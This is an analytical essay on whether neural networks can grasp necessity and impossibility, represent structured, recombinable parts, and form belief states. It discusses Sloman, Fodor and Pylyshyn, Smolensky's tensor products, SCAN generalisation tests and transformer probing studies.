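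Even an event with a probability of exactly 1 doesn't have to happen. If you pick a point at random on a line from 0 to 1, the probability of missing the exact midpoint is 1, yet you could hit it. Conversely, someone who hasn't looked up the trillionth digit of π should give a probability of about 1/2 to its being even, though it either has to be even or can't be. The second premise therefore seems right, but it is compatible with a learner being 90% confident that something is impossible. The impossibility is part of what the learner believes, and the probability measures how confident it is in that belief. A mathematician who has checked a long proof only once is in the same position.

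People's judgments also seem to involve more than likelihood. In *Shades of Zero*, Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025) asked 149 people whether phrases such as "washing your hair with" shampoo, detergent, a rainbow or applause were probable, improbable, impossible or nonsense. Participants readily separated the impossible from the nonsensical. Yet when people rated how likely the events were from 0 to 100, they put both kinds near zero, with no detectable difference. This fits Sloman's second premise, though a scale that stops at zero can't show much difference between one chance in a million and one in a trillion. Hu and colleagues leave open whether the categories differ in kind or only in degree.

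### Are mathematical truths necessary?

Empiricists have doubted the first premise. John Stuart Mill thought that arithmetic and geometry rest on experience like all other knowledge, and that their truths seem necessary because we have never met an exception. The history of geometry gives this view some support. Immanuel Kant, whose account of mathematics Sloman defends, took Euclid's geometry to be necessarily true of space, and physicists have since found that physical space isn't Euclidean.

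Sloman replies in *Gaps Between Human and Artificial Mathematics* that this shows only that Kant chose some bad examples. Mathematicians discovered, without measuring anything, that part of Euclid's geometry has several incompatible extensions, and this is itself a necessary truth.

The reply works, but it makes necessity depend on assumptions, as Pardoe's proof shows. A triangle on a globe can run from the North Pole down to the equator, a quarter of the way round it, and back up to the pole. Its three right angles add up to 270°, yet the arrow still ends up pointing the opposite way. The proof therefore assumes that an arrow never turns when you slide it along a straight line. This holds on a flat surface but not on a globe, and it is easy to find the proof obvious without noticing the assumption. The angles must add up to 180° if the surface is flat, just as the gears must turn in opposite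 directions if they are rigid and stay in contact.

Sloman's argument needs only this conditional kind of necessity. Finding something obvious doesn't make it necessary in this sense, and Sloman accepts that mathematicians make mistakes, though they often find and correct them. An empiricist can still say that we trust the rules of proof because they have worked so far. Even then, a theory of reasoning has to explain how people distinguish between what follows from some assumptions and what has merely always happened.

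### What a learner can get from statistics

The third premise is the weakest, because the fact that a system learned from statistics doesn't settle what it learned.

Suppose gear wheels stand in a closed ring, each meshing with its two neighbours. Neighbours must turn in opposite directions, so a ring of four can turn, but a ring of three, or any other odd number, jams. Someone trains a network on rings of up to 20 wheels, each labelled "turns" or "jams". The network might memorise the answers and be unable to judge a ring of 21. Or it might learn to go round the ring, switching direction at each wheel, and check whether the last wheel clashes with the first. It would then be right about a ring of 2,001 wheels. The training would be the same in both cases, and the score on it might be too. One has to test the network or look inside it to find out which method it learned. Researchers have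 found small networks that did learn exact algorithms from examples.

In a note he later added to the online edition of *The Computer Revolution in Philosophy*, Sloman (1978) described the successes of statistical learning as "narrowly bounded by the data used". He thinks people go beyond their data because they have theories that generate new cases. His description of statistical learning may be fair for many networks, but it is a claim about what they have learned, and it doesn't follow from the fact that they learned from data.

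Sloman's own view of evolution also counts against the premise. He calls evolution a "blind theorem prover" because he thinks it discovered and used mathematical structures without any mind to understand them, and eventually produced brains like Euclid's. Natural selection favours whatever has worked in the past, and neither it nor an error measure can detect necessity. If such a process can produce a mathematician, then being driven by past results doesn't by itself prevent a process from producing one. Sloman could answer that evolution had better materials to work with than weighted connections, but then his objection would be to the materials rather than to statistics.

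This objection doesn't show that the network has everything the older person has, because a network that goes round the ring correctly may still not understand that odd rings *must* jam. Sloman suggests that some animals solve new spatial problems without knowing why their solutions work, and he says the same of electronic calculators.

### Can a network represent impossibility?

In 2018 Sloman made a stronger claim, that trainable networks "cannot even express the idea of something being impossible". Taken literally, this is false. A unit that adds two inputs computes "or" if its threshold is 0.5, and raising the threshold to 1.5 makes it compute "and". A unit with one input weighted −1 and a threshold of −0.5 computes "not". An engineer can build any finite piece of logic out of such units.

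She could, for example, build a network for Johnson-Laird's two statements about the pie and the cake. The table could have neither on it, only the pie, only the cake, or both. For each of these four tables, a small group of units computes whether both statements would be true of it. An "or" unit combines the four results, and a "not" unit reverses its output, so the "not" unit is on exactly when no possible table fits both statements. It would be on for Johnson-Laird's statements, and off if she rewired the network for a different second statement that allowed a pie without a cake. Sloman himself says that impossibility usually concerns the possible variants of some local part of the world, not whole alternative universes, and by that account the unit represents an impossibility.

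Everything this network does comes from its designer, and it has only four cases to check. Neither a person nor a network could check every triangle one at a time. People reason about a triangle in general, in a finite number of steps, and a network would have to do the same. Sloman is more convincing when he says that networks can't express necessity if they "merely record categories encountered so far and their relative frequencies". The trigram model is one such system, but many trained networks do more than that.

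There is also some evidence from networks that nobody designed for this purpose. Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Is This Just Fantasy?*, gave language models pairs of sentences that differed mainly in whether the event was possible, such as baking a cake in an oven and baking one in a freezer. For each pair, they subtracted one activation vector from the other, and they averaged the differences to get a direction v. They then tested v on new pairs, and counted a pair as correct if

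x₊ · v > x₋ · v

where x₊ and x₋ are the model's activation vectors for the two sentences and the dot measures how far each one extends along v. They also found directions for other pairs of categories, including the improbable and the impossible. In models with at least two billion weights, these directions on average sorted new sentences at least as well as the probabilities that the models gave to the sentences, and sometimes far better.

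So these models carry information about impossibility that we can't simply infer from the probabilities they assign to sentences. Lepori and colleagues also report preliminary evidence that steering a model with the directions changes its output, which suggests that the model uses this information. But most of the impossible events in the study break laws of nature. A model could learn from text which sorts of things people treat as impossible, much as the toddler learns which way the wheels turn, without being able to work out for itself why any of them is impossible. The result counts against the claim that networks can't represent impossibility at all, but it doesn't show that they can discover that something is impossible.

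### Brains, chemistry and membranes

Sloman argues that people plainly grasp impossibility, so brains must have powers that artificial networks lack. This is his response to the objection that brains are networks too, so if no network could represent impossibility, people couldn't either. He suspects the difference between brains and artificial networks may lie in chemistry, perhaps in molecular processes below the level of the synapses, the junctions between neurons. He cites Alan Turing's 1950 remark that chemical phenomena are at least as important as electrical ones in the nervous system.

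One of Sloman's examples shows why he looks for something other than digital computation. In a triangle ABC, the corner A moves away from the side BC along a line that crosses BC between B and C. Sloman asked at least 40 people, most of them not mathematicians, what happens to the angle at A, and all of them saw without calculating that it gets smaller. Trigonometry gives the angle for particular measurements. If BC is 2 units long and A moves straight out from the midpoint of BC, the angle is 90° at a distance of 1, 53° at 2 and 28° at 4. But people see that the angle keeps shrinking whatever the measurements.

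They also weren't necessarily relying on a habit such as "further away means smaller", which fails if the line of movement passes outside the segment BC. Suppose A starts on the line through B and C, 1 unit from B and 3 from C, and moves at right angles to that line. The angle at A then grows from zero to 30° before it shrinks again.

Sloman contrasts this kind of thinking with a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, which reads and writes symbols that have no parts on a tape. He proposes a machine with something like a membrane instead of the tape. The machine could stretch and rotate marks on the membrane and compare them before and after these changes.

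There is little evidence for this. Brains use chemistry, but so do the brains of animals that don't prove theorems. Computers can simulate many continuous chemical processes to high accuracy, so Sloman needs to identify one that they can't simulate well enough, and he doesn't. He asks whether digital computers could do the same job but leaves the question open.

Sloman's own argument about the gears also applies to the membrane. Watching marks move as a membrane stretches shows only what happened to those marks. Sloman concedes that it isn't clear what would have to be added for the machine to detect that a change is necessary. His theory most needs to explain that addition, and if someone does work it out, it might operate just as well on a digital representation of the triangle.

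### Proving that something must be so, and recognising it

The fourth premise, that working out what must be so requires operations on structured parts, is more plausible. Sloman gives the example of a string that passes through a ring. You can pull the string out by either end. In our experience, two pulls usually work faster than one, so a learner relying on past cases might expect pulling both ends to get the string out twice as fast. To see that it won't, you have to represent the two ends separately and notice that the pulls oppose each other.

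People can also know that something is impossible without working it out. Someone may have read that nobody can divide every angle into three equal parts with a ruler and compasses. She is right, but she may not know whether putting two marks on the ruler would help. It would, as Sloman mentions, and Archimedes knew how. A person who had followed the proof could see that it doesn't cover marked rulers. So the premise is best read as a claim about how reasoners discover necessary truths, and a network could satisfy it if training gave the network suitable parts.

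Even discovering a proof may not be enough for Sloman. He discusses a program by Nathaniel Miller that proves theorems with diagrams, partly in Euclid's manner, and says that as far as he can tell, it only finds proofs and expresses nothing about necessity or impossibility. On this view, a system could produce valid proofs without recognising that their conclusions must be true. The distinction is reasonable, since a student can copy out a valid proof without understanding it. So the systems that now write proofs haven't refuted Sloman, although they make it much harder to claim that statistical training leaves a machine unable to do mathematics.

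It is less clear what recognition adds. It may add an explicit concept of necessity that the reasoner applies to her own reasoning. Sloman raised this possibility in 1971 but left it open, because many people recognise valid arguments but become incoherent when asked why one thing follows from another. He was then arguing against John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes, who wanted a robot to prove in a formal language that its plans would work. Sloman thought a robot could act intelligently without explicitly using concepts such as "can". In 2018 he asked more of Miller's program, though by then he wanted to explain mathematicians as well as competent robots.

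Another possibility is that recognition shows in what people do. People who recognise that something is impossible stop looking for it. If they see a magician seem to link two solid rings, they suspect a trick, as Sloman says even young children do. They also know which assumptions their conclusion depends on, so they withdraw it if one of those assumptions fails. One can test whether a machine does the same by removing some teeth from the gears and repeating the question, and researchers have tried language models on altered pulley problems. A machine could pass a few such tests with a better heuristic, so the tests would have to include changes that its training is unlikely to have covered.

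## What it means for a representation to have recombinable parts

Anyone who understands "John loves Mary" also understands "Mary loves John". The two sentences consist of the same three words, each with the same meaning in both. These words are constituents, which are parts of a representation that have their own meaning and contribute it to the whole. "Hn lo" is also part of "John loves Mary", but it isn't a constituent because it means nothing. Neighbouring words don't always form a constituent either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compositionality* (2004) contrasts "the boy believed the book fell", where "the book fell" is a constituent, with "the boy who put the note in the book fell", where it isn't, because it was the boy who fell.

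A representation has recombinable parts only if each part makes the same contribution to the whole in different combinations. Fodor and Pylyshyn (1988), in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, use idioms to show what happens when this condition fails. When "the man kicked the bucket" means that he died, that meaning can't be worked out from the meanings of "kicked" and "bucket", and replacing "bucket" with "pail" leaves only the literal meaning.

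Binding is keeping track of which item fills which role. A listener who gathers that a sentence is about John, Mary and love, but not who loves whom, has identified the constituents but not bound them. Systematicity means that anyone who can think one thought can think others built from the same parts. Productivity is the ability to build and understand any number of new thoughts from a limited stock of parts. For example, people can keep extending "the cat that ate the rat that lived in the house that Jack built", and listeners can still follow it.

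Whether people are really productive in this sense is disputed, because nobody lives long enough to understand infinitely many sentences. David Rumelhart and James McClelland, who led the revival of neural networks in the 1980s, pointed out that people can hardly process "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved". Fodor and Pylyshyn answered that such sentences overload memory, and that people do better with more time or a pencil and paper. But they preferred to argue from systematicity, which doesn't require assuming that mental capacity is unlimited.

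### Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument

Someone who learned English from an enormous phrase book could learn to say "Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat" without knowing how to say "Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat", because you can learn any phrase in the book without the others. Native speakers who can say one can always say the other. Fodor and Pylyshyn held that the same is true of thought, since understanding a sentence involves having the thought it expresses. They extended the claim to animals that don't speak. They were prepared to bet that if you can teach an animal to choose the picture in which the square is larger than the triangle, you can also teach it to choose the one in which the triangle is larger.

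This can hardly be a coincidence, and Fodor and Pylyshyn explain it by proposing that the mental representations of the two thoughts are made of the same parts, put together by the same rules. A neural network without such parts leaves systematicity unexplained, while one that has them is only a way of building a symbol system out of neurons, just as a computer is a way of building one out of transistors. Either way, networks don't offer a rival to what Fodor and Pylyshyn called the classical theory, which holds that thinking consists of operations on structured symbols.

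Fodor and Pylyshyn compared two simple machines. The classical one has a tape, and whenever an expression of the form "P and Q" appears on the tape, the machine writes P. The other is a network in which a node labelled "A and B" excites a node labelled "A". Both machines infer A from "A and B", but only the classical machine uses a representation that contains "A" as a part. The network's "A and B" node has no parts. Its label does, but the network would run the same way if the node had a different label.

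The network can draw an inference from some sentences but miss it in others of the same form. A designer could connect the nodes so that the network infers "John went to the store" from "John and Mary went to the store" and from a version naming four people, but not from one naming three. The classical machine's rule applies to all three sentences because it depends only on their form. Fodor and Pylyshyn concluded that such gaps would be widespread if minds were networks of this kind, but they are not.

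A representation spread over many units doesn't necessarily have recombinable parts. A network could use three units to represent "John loves Mary" by the activities (1, 0, 1) and "Mary loves John" by (0, 1, 1), without any of those units having anything to do with John.

### How systematic is thought?

The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that some opponents consider systematicity and productivity more limited than the argument assumes, and Hampton (2017), in *Compositionality and Concepts*, cites critics who doubt how systematic grammar is. Exceptions are easy to find. For example, "Tom weighs eighty kilos" makes sense, but "eighty kilos weigh Tom" doesn't.

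A defender can reply that "eighty kilos" isn't the right kind of phrase to swap with "Tom". That is surely correct, but it could make the claim empty. If we decide which phrases are of the same kind by checking which swaps people understand, people will be systematic by definition. We need some other way to identify the kinds. Fodor and Pylyshyn cite one piece of independent evidence, from the psychologist Steven Pinker, that children never go through a stage of giving noun phrases a different internal structure before the verb than after it.

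Smolensky disputed the assumption that parts keep their meaning across contexts. He argued that the representation of coffee would be quite different depending on whether it was extracted from the representation of a can with coffee, a tree with coffee or a man with coffee. Fodor and Pylyshyn replied that some inferences depend on constant meanings. For example, if turtles are slower than rabbits, and rabbits are slower than Ferraris, then turtles are slower than Ferraris. This wouldn't follow if "slower than" meant something a little different for animals and for cars. Similar meanings wouldn't be enough either, unless someone could say what kind of similarity makes the inference valid.

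For reasoning, I would put more weight on the reply, though the two positions are less opposed than they look. A representation of coffee could have a constant component and others that vary with the container. An inference could then rely on the constant component, while the varying components could affect what else comes to mind.

### Do parts explain it?

Fodor and Pylyshyn said that one has to specify a mechanism that produces systematicity, and they knew of only one, the classical architecture. A network's designer could make sure that every network with a node for "John loves Mary" also has one for "Mary loves John", but in their view this only stipulates systematicity, which isn't enough.

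Having constituents doesn't guarantee systematicity. If a symbol system's only rule for sentences allows "John" and "Tom" before the verb and "Mary" and "Ann" after it, the system can build "John loves Mary" from its constituents but can't build "Mary loves John". So a classical system needs the right rules as well as constituents, much as a network needs the right weights, and in both cases we still have to explain where those rules or weights come from.

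Constituents let a system represent many relations with few elements. Among 1,000 people there are 999,000 ways for one to love another. A system with a separate node for each needs 999,000 nodes, while a system with constituents needs 1,000 names, one verb and one rule. The first system could lack the node for "Mary loves John", but the second would need an extra rule to exclude it. Systematicity is therefore much more likely in a system with constituents, which is a weaker conclusion than Fodor and Pylyshyn wanted but still a useful one.

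### Parts inside, and parts one can get back

The philosopher Tim van Gelder (1989), in *Compositionality and the Explanation of Cognitive Processes*, objected that Fodor and Pylyshyn had considered only one way of having parts, which he called concatenative. The whole physically contains its parts, as a written sentence contains its words. In what he called a functionally compositional scheme, the whole need not contain its parts, but general and reliable procedures must exist for building the whole from the parts and for getting the parts back.

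His example comes from a method of turning logical formulas into numbers. Let 3 stand for "not" and 5 for the sentence P. To encode "not P", raise the first prime number to the power 3 and the second to the power 5, and multiply the results:

2³ × 3⁵ = 8 × 243 = 1944

You can recover the parts by dividing. The number 1944 divides by 2 three times and then by 3 five times, so the symbols were 3 and 5, in that order. The reverse order would have given 2⁵ × 3³ = 864. Yet the numeral 1944 contains neither a 3 nor a 5, which illustrates van Gelder's point that "representations of structure need not be structured representations".

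He listed several networks that worked this way. In one, by Jordan Pollack, a pattern of activity stored a whole sequence of items. The network could retrieve the items in order quite reliably, although nobody could identify a part of the pattern that stood for any one of them. In *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, Chater and Oaksford (1990) also cited many attempts to put structured representations into networks, and concluded that such representations couldn't be the main disagreement between the two sides.

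### Who loves whom, in numbers

Smolensky's tensor product is the clearest of these methods. Give each person and each role a short list of numbers, or vector:

| | Vector |
|---|---|
| John | (1, 2) |
| Mary | (3, 1) |
| Agent (the one who loves) | (1, 0) |
| Patient (the one who is loved) | (0, 1) |

Adding the two names gives (4, 3) whoever loves whom, so a network that only added them would lose the binding. The tensor product keeps it by multiplying every number in the name by every number in the role. John as agent becomes a small grid, or matrix, with rows (1, 0) and (2, 0). Mary as patient has rows (0, 3) and (0, 1). Adding the two matrices gives the representation of "John loves Mary":

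M = John ⊗ agent + Mary ⊗ patient = rows (1, 3) and (2, 1)

To find out who does the loving, multiply M by the agent vector. The top row gives 1 × 1 + 3 × 0 = 1, and the bottom row gives 2 × 1 + 1 × 0 = 2. The result is (1, 2), which is John. Multiplying by the patient vector gives (3, 1), which is Mary. For "Mary loves John" the matrix has rows (3, 1) and (1, 2), so the two thoughts no longer look the same. (A fuller version would add a third role for the verb.)

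The recovery is this simple only because the two role vectors are at right angles to each other. If the patient role were (0.6, 0.8), M would have rows (2.8, 2.4) and (2.6, 0.8), and multiplying it by the agent vector would give (2.8, 2.6), which is John plus 0.6 times Mary. Multiplying M by (1, −0.75) instead would cancel Mary's contribution and recover John exactly. Such a vector exists as long as neither role vector is a multiple of the other.

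The tensor product method answers an objection that Fodor and Pylyshyn raised against an earlier proposal of Hinton's. If a network has one feature for John-as-agent and an unrelated feature for John-as-patient, nothing explains why a mind with one should have the other. Hinton's family network has this problem because it uses different units for Colin in a question and Colin in an answer. In the tensor product, both features are built from the same vector for John, using the same kind of multiplication.

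Longer thoughts need larger representations, however. To represent "Tom thinks that John loves Mary", the network has to bind the whole matrix M to a role, which doubles the number of entries from four to eight. Every further level of embedding doubles it again. A network with a fixed number of units will run out of units or have to approximate, though Rumelhart and McClelland noted that people also lose track of deeply embedded sentences.

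### Do recovered parts do any work?

Fodor and Pylyshyn insisted that in a classical machine the parts of a symbol are physically present, and that their structure causes what the machine does next. When a network holds M, does John's vector affect what the network does, or is it only something a mathematician could extract? Fodor and Brian McLaughlin rejected Smolensky's solution in 1990, and the debate went on for years.

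With the roles in the table, the first column of M is John's vector, (1, 2). If we rotate both role vectors through the same angle, so that the agent is (0.6, 0.8) and the patient is (−0.8, 0.6), the matrix for "John loves Mary" has rows (−1.8, 2.6) and (0.4, 2.2). Neither name's vector appears in this matrix, but multiplying it by the new agent vector still gives (1, 2). A later layer of a network computes weighted sums anyway, so it can recover John's vector equally easily from either matrix. It is hard to see why the vector's being visible in only one of them should affect what it can cause.

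A later layer can also use the structure without first extracting either person. Multiplying the original M by a matrix with rows (0, 1) and (1, 0) swaps its columns, which turns "John loves Mary" into "Mary loves John". The same four weights work for any two people, including people the network has never encountered together. Fodor and Pylyshyn thought networks couldn't perform this kind of operation on form.

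For van Gelder's purposes, though, the parts must be usable by some other process in the network, not just recoverable in principle. If 1944 were stored as the activity of a single unit, its prime factors would still encode "not P". But an ordinary layer of a network can't factorise numbers, and it would treat 1944 as almost identical to 1945, which doesn't encode a formula at all.

Replacing a part of a representation can show whether that part affects the network's answers. For example, replacing John's contribution as agent in M with that of Ann, whose vector is (2, 2), gives a matrix with rows (2, 3) and (2, 1). If the network then answers every question as if Ann is the lover and Mary is still the beloved, the part affects those answers. Researchers have used interventions like this to find binding mechanisms in language models.

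A defender of the classical theory can accept all of this and say that such a network merely implements a symbol system. *Systematicity redux* sets out the dilemma that a network either can't explain systematicity or explains it by using the classical theory it was meant to replace. *On being systematically connectionist* (1994) lists several models proposed as answers and judges it generally unclear whether they succeed. *Connectionism and the language of thought* (1994) disputes the dilemma itself.

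Whether networks are a new theory of the human mind or a new way of implementing the old one matters a good deal, but much less for the question of whether reasoning needs recombinable parts, since a network that implements a symbol system has them. Fodor and Pylyshyn never denied that a network could implement one. They described learning in networks as a kind of statistical modelling, but they didn't show that training would fail to produce a symbol system. We can only find out whether it would by training networks and testing what they can do.

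### Tests with new combinations

Phillips (1994), in *Connectionism and Systematicity*, argued that standard networks, as researchers then used them, could not show strong systematicity, which is roughly the ability to handle words in positions where they never appeared during training. He also thought that van Gelder's distinction between two ways of having parts wasn't the critical issue.

Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni introduced the best-known test, SCAN, in *Generalization without systematicity* (2017). The network reads a command in a tiny artificial language, such as "walk twice", and has to produce the right series of actions, in this case WALK WALK. Lake and Baroni trained recurrent networks, which read a sentence one word at a time, and divided the commands into training and test sets in three ways. The first division was random. In the second, the test commands called for longer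 series of actions than any in training. In the third, the training commands included a particular verb, such as "jump", only by itself. The network then had to work out what "jump twice" meant from "jump" and from what "twice" did to "walk", "run" and "look".

According to *Compositionality decomposed* (2019), the networks were almost perfect on the random division and did very poorly on the other two. Lake and Baroni concluded that the networks could generalise without being systematic. A person who learns a new adjective, "daxy", can immediately use it in any number of sentences, and the networks could do nothing like this. Lake and Baroni thought this was probably one reason the networks needed very large training sets.

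Failing the "jump" test is weaker evidence against a network than it seems, because the training data don't settle how "jump" can be used. "Walk" and "run" occur in many kinds of commands, while "jump" always occurs alone. A learner could reasonably conclude either that "jump" is a verb like the others or that people only use it by itself. English speakers prefer the first conclusion because they have met thousands of verbs. *Compositional generalization in a deep seq2seq model by separating syntax and semantics* (2019) makes the related point that the networks fail because they memorise biases present in the training set. *Jump to better conclusions* (2018) argues, conversely, that success on SCAN doesn't necessarily require strong generalisation.

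Lake, Baroni and João Loula therefore tried a fairer version in *Rearranging the Familiar* (2018). The network had seen "jump", "around" and "right" in many combinations, but never "jump around right". Recurrent networks generalised considerably but still didn't learn the rules. Other researchers then got better results by changing the design. A recurrent network that processed syntax and meaning separately did substantially better on the "jump" test than other recurrent networks. Convolutional networks, which process neighbouring words together, also improved on recurrent ones, but *Compositionality decomposed* reports that their errors followed no pattern, as if they hadn't fully learned any of the rules. Some networks became compositional even without a change in design. *Jump to better conclusions* describes a study in which researchers trained many identical recurrent networks from different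 random starting weights on a task of combining functions, and a small number of them became compositional.

In 2023, Lake and Baroni changed the training instead. They gave a transformer many small puzzles, each with its own made-up words and rules, so memorising what a word meant in one puzzle didn't help in the next. The network had to learn how to work out new words from a few examples and combine them. It became about as systematic as people on puzzles of the same kind, and made similar mistakes. It still failed when the answers were longer than those it had practised on. So an ordinary network can learn to be systematic, at least within limits, if its training rewards that.

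Nobody can run the original "jump" test on a commercial language model, because that would mean removing nearly every sentence with a particular verb from its training text. SCAN is also public, so a current model may have been trained on it. Researchers instead have to give a model two versions of a task that need the same procedure and check whether it does equally well on both. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) collects some examples. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, could add three pencils, two pens and four erasers, but in all three trials it answered ten for three chickens, two ducks and four geese. GPT-4 gets such sums right with every kind of object. In April 2025, GPT-4o could replace only the first, third, fifth and seventh numbers in a list, but failed to do the same with words. It could also draw a man's hand with an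 extra thumb, but not an ape's.

These are anecdotes, with about three attempts at each task, and OpenAI has replaced GPT-4o several times since. They also have other explanations. GPT-3 might have had one procedure for adding and misread the number of geese. Replacing words is harder than replacing numbers, because the model tends to make the result a grammatical sentence. People are also uneven in this way, as they were on the compass problems.

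Success wouldn't settle the matter either. Kumar and colleagues point out that GPT-4 might add animals correctly because it now has a single procedure for adding, or because it was trained on so many sums that its separate procedures cover every case anyone tries. We would have to look inside the model to find out which.

### Two networks that draw the same skull

A program could draw a face with two round eyes by colouring a point (x, y) black whenever

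(|x| − 3)² + y² < 1

where |x| is the distance from the vertical line down the middle of the face. It could also use a separate rule for each eye:

(x − 3)² + y² < 1 or (x + 3)² + y² < 1

The pictures are identical, but changing the 3 to a 4 in the single rule moves both eyes outwards. The pair of rules contains two 3s, and changing only one of them makes the face lopsided.

Kumar and colleagues call a representation fractured if it splits what should be one concept into disconnected pieces that do the same job in different places, as the pair of rules does. It is entangled if things that should be independent affect each other, for example if changing the colour of someone's hair in a picture also changes the leaves behind her. They hypothesise that ordinary training towards a fixed objective tends to produce "fractured entangled representations", even when performance is excellent. They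 contrast these with an ideal "unified factored representation", in which each capability exists once and doesn't interfere with the others.

The test used networks that each draw one picture. Each network takes a point's position and its distance from the centre, and outputs the point's colour. Because the input points form a flat grid, one can also display the activity of each unit inside the network as a picture.

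One of their networks, which draws a skull, came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures. A visitor chose one or more of 15 images as parents, and the program made the next generation by altering the parents' networks, sometimes adding units. Nobody was aiming for a skull. Kumar and colleagues then took a network with the same layout, gave it random weights and trained it in the usual way to copy the picture. The two skulls look the same.

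The two networks are very different inside. In the Picbreeder network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and different units correspond to the overall shape, the eyes, the nose and the mouth. The trained network's first twelve layers are a patchwork, and the two halves become symmetrical only in the final layer. Kumar and colleagues also varied one weight at a time. One weight in the Picbreeder network opens and closes the mouth, and another makes the skull wink, while every weight they varied in the trained network only distorted the picture.

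The trained network may have separate parts that don't line up with single units or weights. The turned tensor product shows that this can happen, since no entry in its matrix is specific to John. To check for such parts, Kumar and colleagues repeated the test with combinations of units and with random directions of change in the weights. The Picbreeder skull still varied in meaningful ways, and the trained one still lost its structure. These results make it much less plausible that the trained network has such parts, though they don't rule out every way of dividing it up.

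The comparison is less fair as a test of training methods. Picbreeder makes new pictures by changing weights slightly, and people keep the ones they like, so any network that survives many generations has already passed a test close to the one Kumar and colleagues used to compare the two. The trained network never had to produce a second picture, so it gained nothing from representing symmetry. Kumar and colleagues don't claim that Picbreeder's method is better, and they stress that the fixed target, rather than back-propagation, may be to blame. In an earlier study, networks explicitly evolved to match a Picbreeder image were also more bloated than the originals.

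The skulls do show that even all of a network's outputs don't determine whether one can vary its parts separately. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) explains in causal terms that two representations can be equivalent on everything observed but differ in what they predict after an intervention. The tide table and the tide machine differ in the same way.

A shorter description is not always more useful. A single rule for both eyes is shorter than a separate rule for each, but it can't make the face wink. Kumar and colleagues argue similarly against equating intelligence with compression, because the most compressed network for a skull might have no separate control for the jaw. The parts a representation should have depend on the changes it will need to handle, which can't be inferred from a single picture.

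A language model is trained on far more data than a network that learns to draw one picture. Kumar and colleagues suggest that future work train a network to draw two skulls, then four, eight and eventually trillions. At some point, representing symmetry once might become more efficient than learning the two halves of every skull separately. Or the network might just accumulate more patchwork and make fewer errors.

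## What good prediction demands of the predictor

Someone flips a fair coin repeatedly, writing 0 for heads and 11 for tails. The result might begin 0110111100. Mathematicians call this the even process, because the number of 1s between any two 0s is always even. A reader who sees only the symbols has to predict each one before it appears. After 0, 1, 1, a new flip is due, so the next symbol is 0 with probability 1/2. After 0, 1, 1, 1, the writer is halfway through a pair, so the next symbol must be 1.

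A trigram model uses only the last two symbols, so it can't distinguish these two cases. A longer window helps, but a long enough run of 1s will fill any window. If a model counts what follows each string of ten symbols, its window will contain only 1s at one position in 32. It will then give 0 a probability of 1/3, when the correct probability is either 1/2 or 0. With a window of twenty symbols, this happens at one position in 1,024.

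A machine with two states does better. In the first state, it gives 0 and 1 equal probabilities. If a 0 comes, it stays there, and if a 1 comes, it moves to the second state, where it predicts another 1 with certainty and moves back when that 1 arrives. Once it has seen a single 0, it always gives the correct probabilities, even in runs of 1s longer than any before. Both the counting model and this machine predict statistically, and both could be fitted to the same string, but only the machine keeps track of what the writer is doing.

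### Causal states and belief states

Computational mechanics, a theory that grew out of the study of chaotic systems, generalises the example. Two pasts belong to the same causal state if they give the same probability to every possible future:

P(future | past₁) = P(future | past₂) for every future

In the even process, the pasts 0, 1, 1 and 0, 0 belong to the same causal state because a new flip follows both. The past 0, 1, 1, 1 belongs to another. A predictor that treats two pasts alike when their futures differ will sooner or later make a worse prediction than it could have. So a predictor that keeps only a summary of the past must distinguish at least the causal states to predict as well as possible.

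Pasts can differ in this way even when they lead to the same prediction for the next symbol. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) describes a process that repeats 0, then 1, then a random bit. Suppose two readers start partway through. One sees 0, 1 and knows that the random bit comes next, followed by a 0. The other sees 1, 0 and can't tell whether the 0 was the random bit. Both should give the next symbol a 50% chance of being 0, but for the symbol after that, the first reader should be certain of a 0 and the second should give it a 25% chance.

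The second reader has a belief state, which is a probability for each state the writer might be in. Bayes' rule updates it with every symbol x:

new belief in state j = Σᵢ (belief in i) · P(writes x and moves to j | i) / P(x)

At the start, the second reader gives each of the three positions in the cycle a probability of 1/3. The 1 is twice as likely to be the fixed 1 as the random bit, so the next symbol is the random bit with probability 2/3 and the fixed 0 with probability 1/3. After the reader sees a 0, those two possibilities are equally likely. Predicting the sequence takes more work than writing it because the reader has to infer which step comes next, while the writer always knows.

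### Belief states in transformers

Shai and colleagues tested whether transformers learn belief states when trained only to predict the next symbol. The first process they used had three hidden states and three symbols. The beliefs an ideal reader can reach, plotted as points in a triangle, form a fractal. They trained a transformer on this process, then used linear regression to look for the ideal reader's beliefs in its 64-number activation vectors. They found a plane in the activation space where the same fractal appeared.

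Regression can sometimes find a pattern that isn't there, so the researchers ran several checks. The fractal emerged gradually during training, and it still appeared when they fitted the regression to 20% of the data and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled the beliefs so that each text was paired with the wrong belief, the regression put every point near the centre of the triangle.

The second process produces two random bits and then a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match. It has 36 belief states, many of which give the same prediction for the next symbol. The beliefs were spread across the transformer's layers, with no single layer containing all of them. The distances between the network's representations of the beliefs closely matched the distances between the ideal beliefs (R² = 0.95), and matched the differences between next-symbol predictions much less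 closely (R² = 0.31). The network was therefore keeping information that is useful only for predicting later symbols.

These are small systems, with three to five hidden states and two or three symbols. A belief state for ordinary language would need more dimensions than a transformer's activation vectors have, so a language model would have to compress it. The regression is also a probe, and Shai and colleagues didn't test whether the network updates its belief state by anything like Bayes' rule. Piotrowski and colleagues studied this in 2025 with one-layer transformers and found that attention performs a restricted version of the update, combining the evidence from earlier positions in parallel instead of one symbol at a time.

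A transformer doesn't have to keep belief states, however. Unlike a recurrent network, which has to carry forward whatever it will need, it can look back at earlier symbols. In the even process, it could recount the 1s since the last 0 at every position. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, therefore add a second training task, in which a small extra network predicts the transformer's next top-layer vector from its current one and the next token. They prove that if a transformer does both tasks perfectly, each vector must be a belief state, which next-token prediction alone doesn't guarantee. They also report that the second task improves results in tests of world modelling, reasoning and planning.

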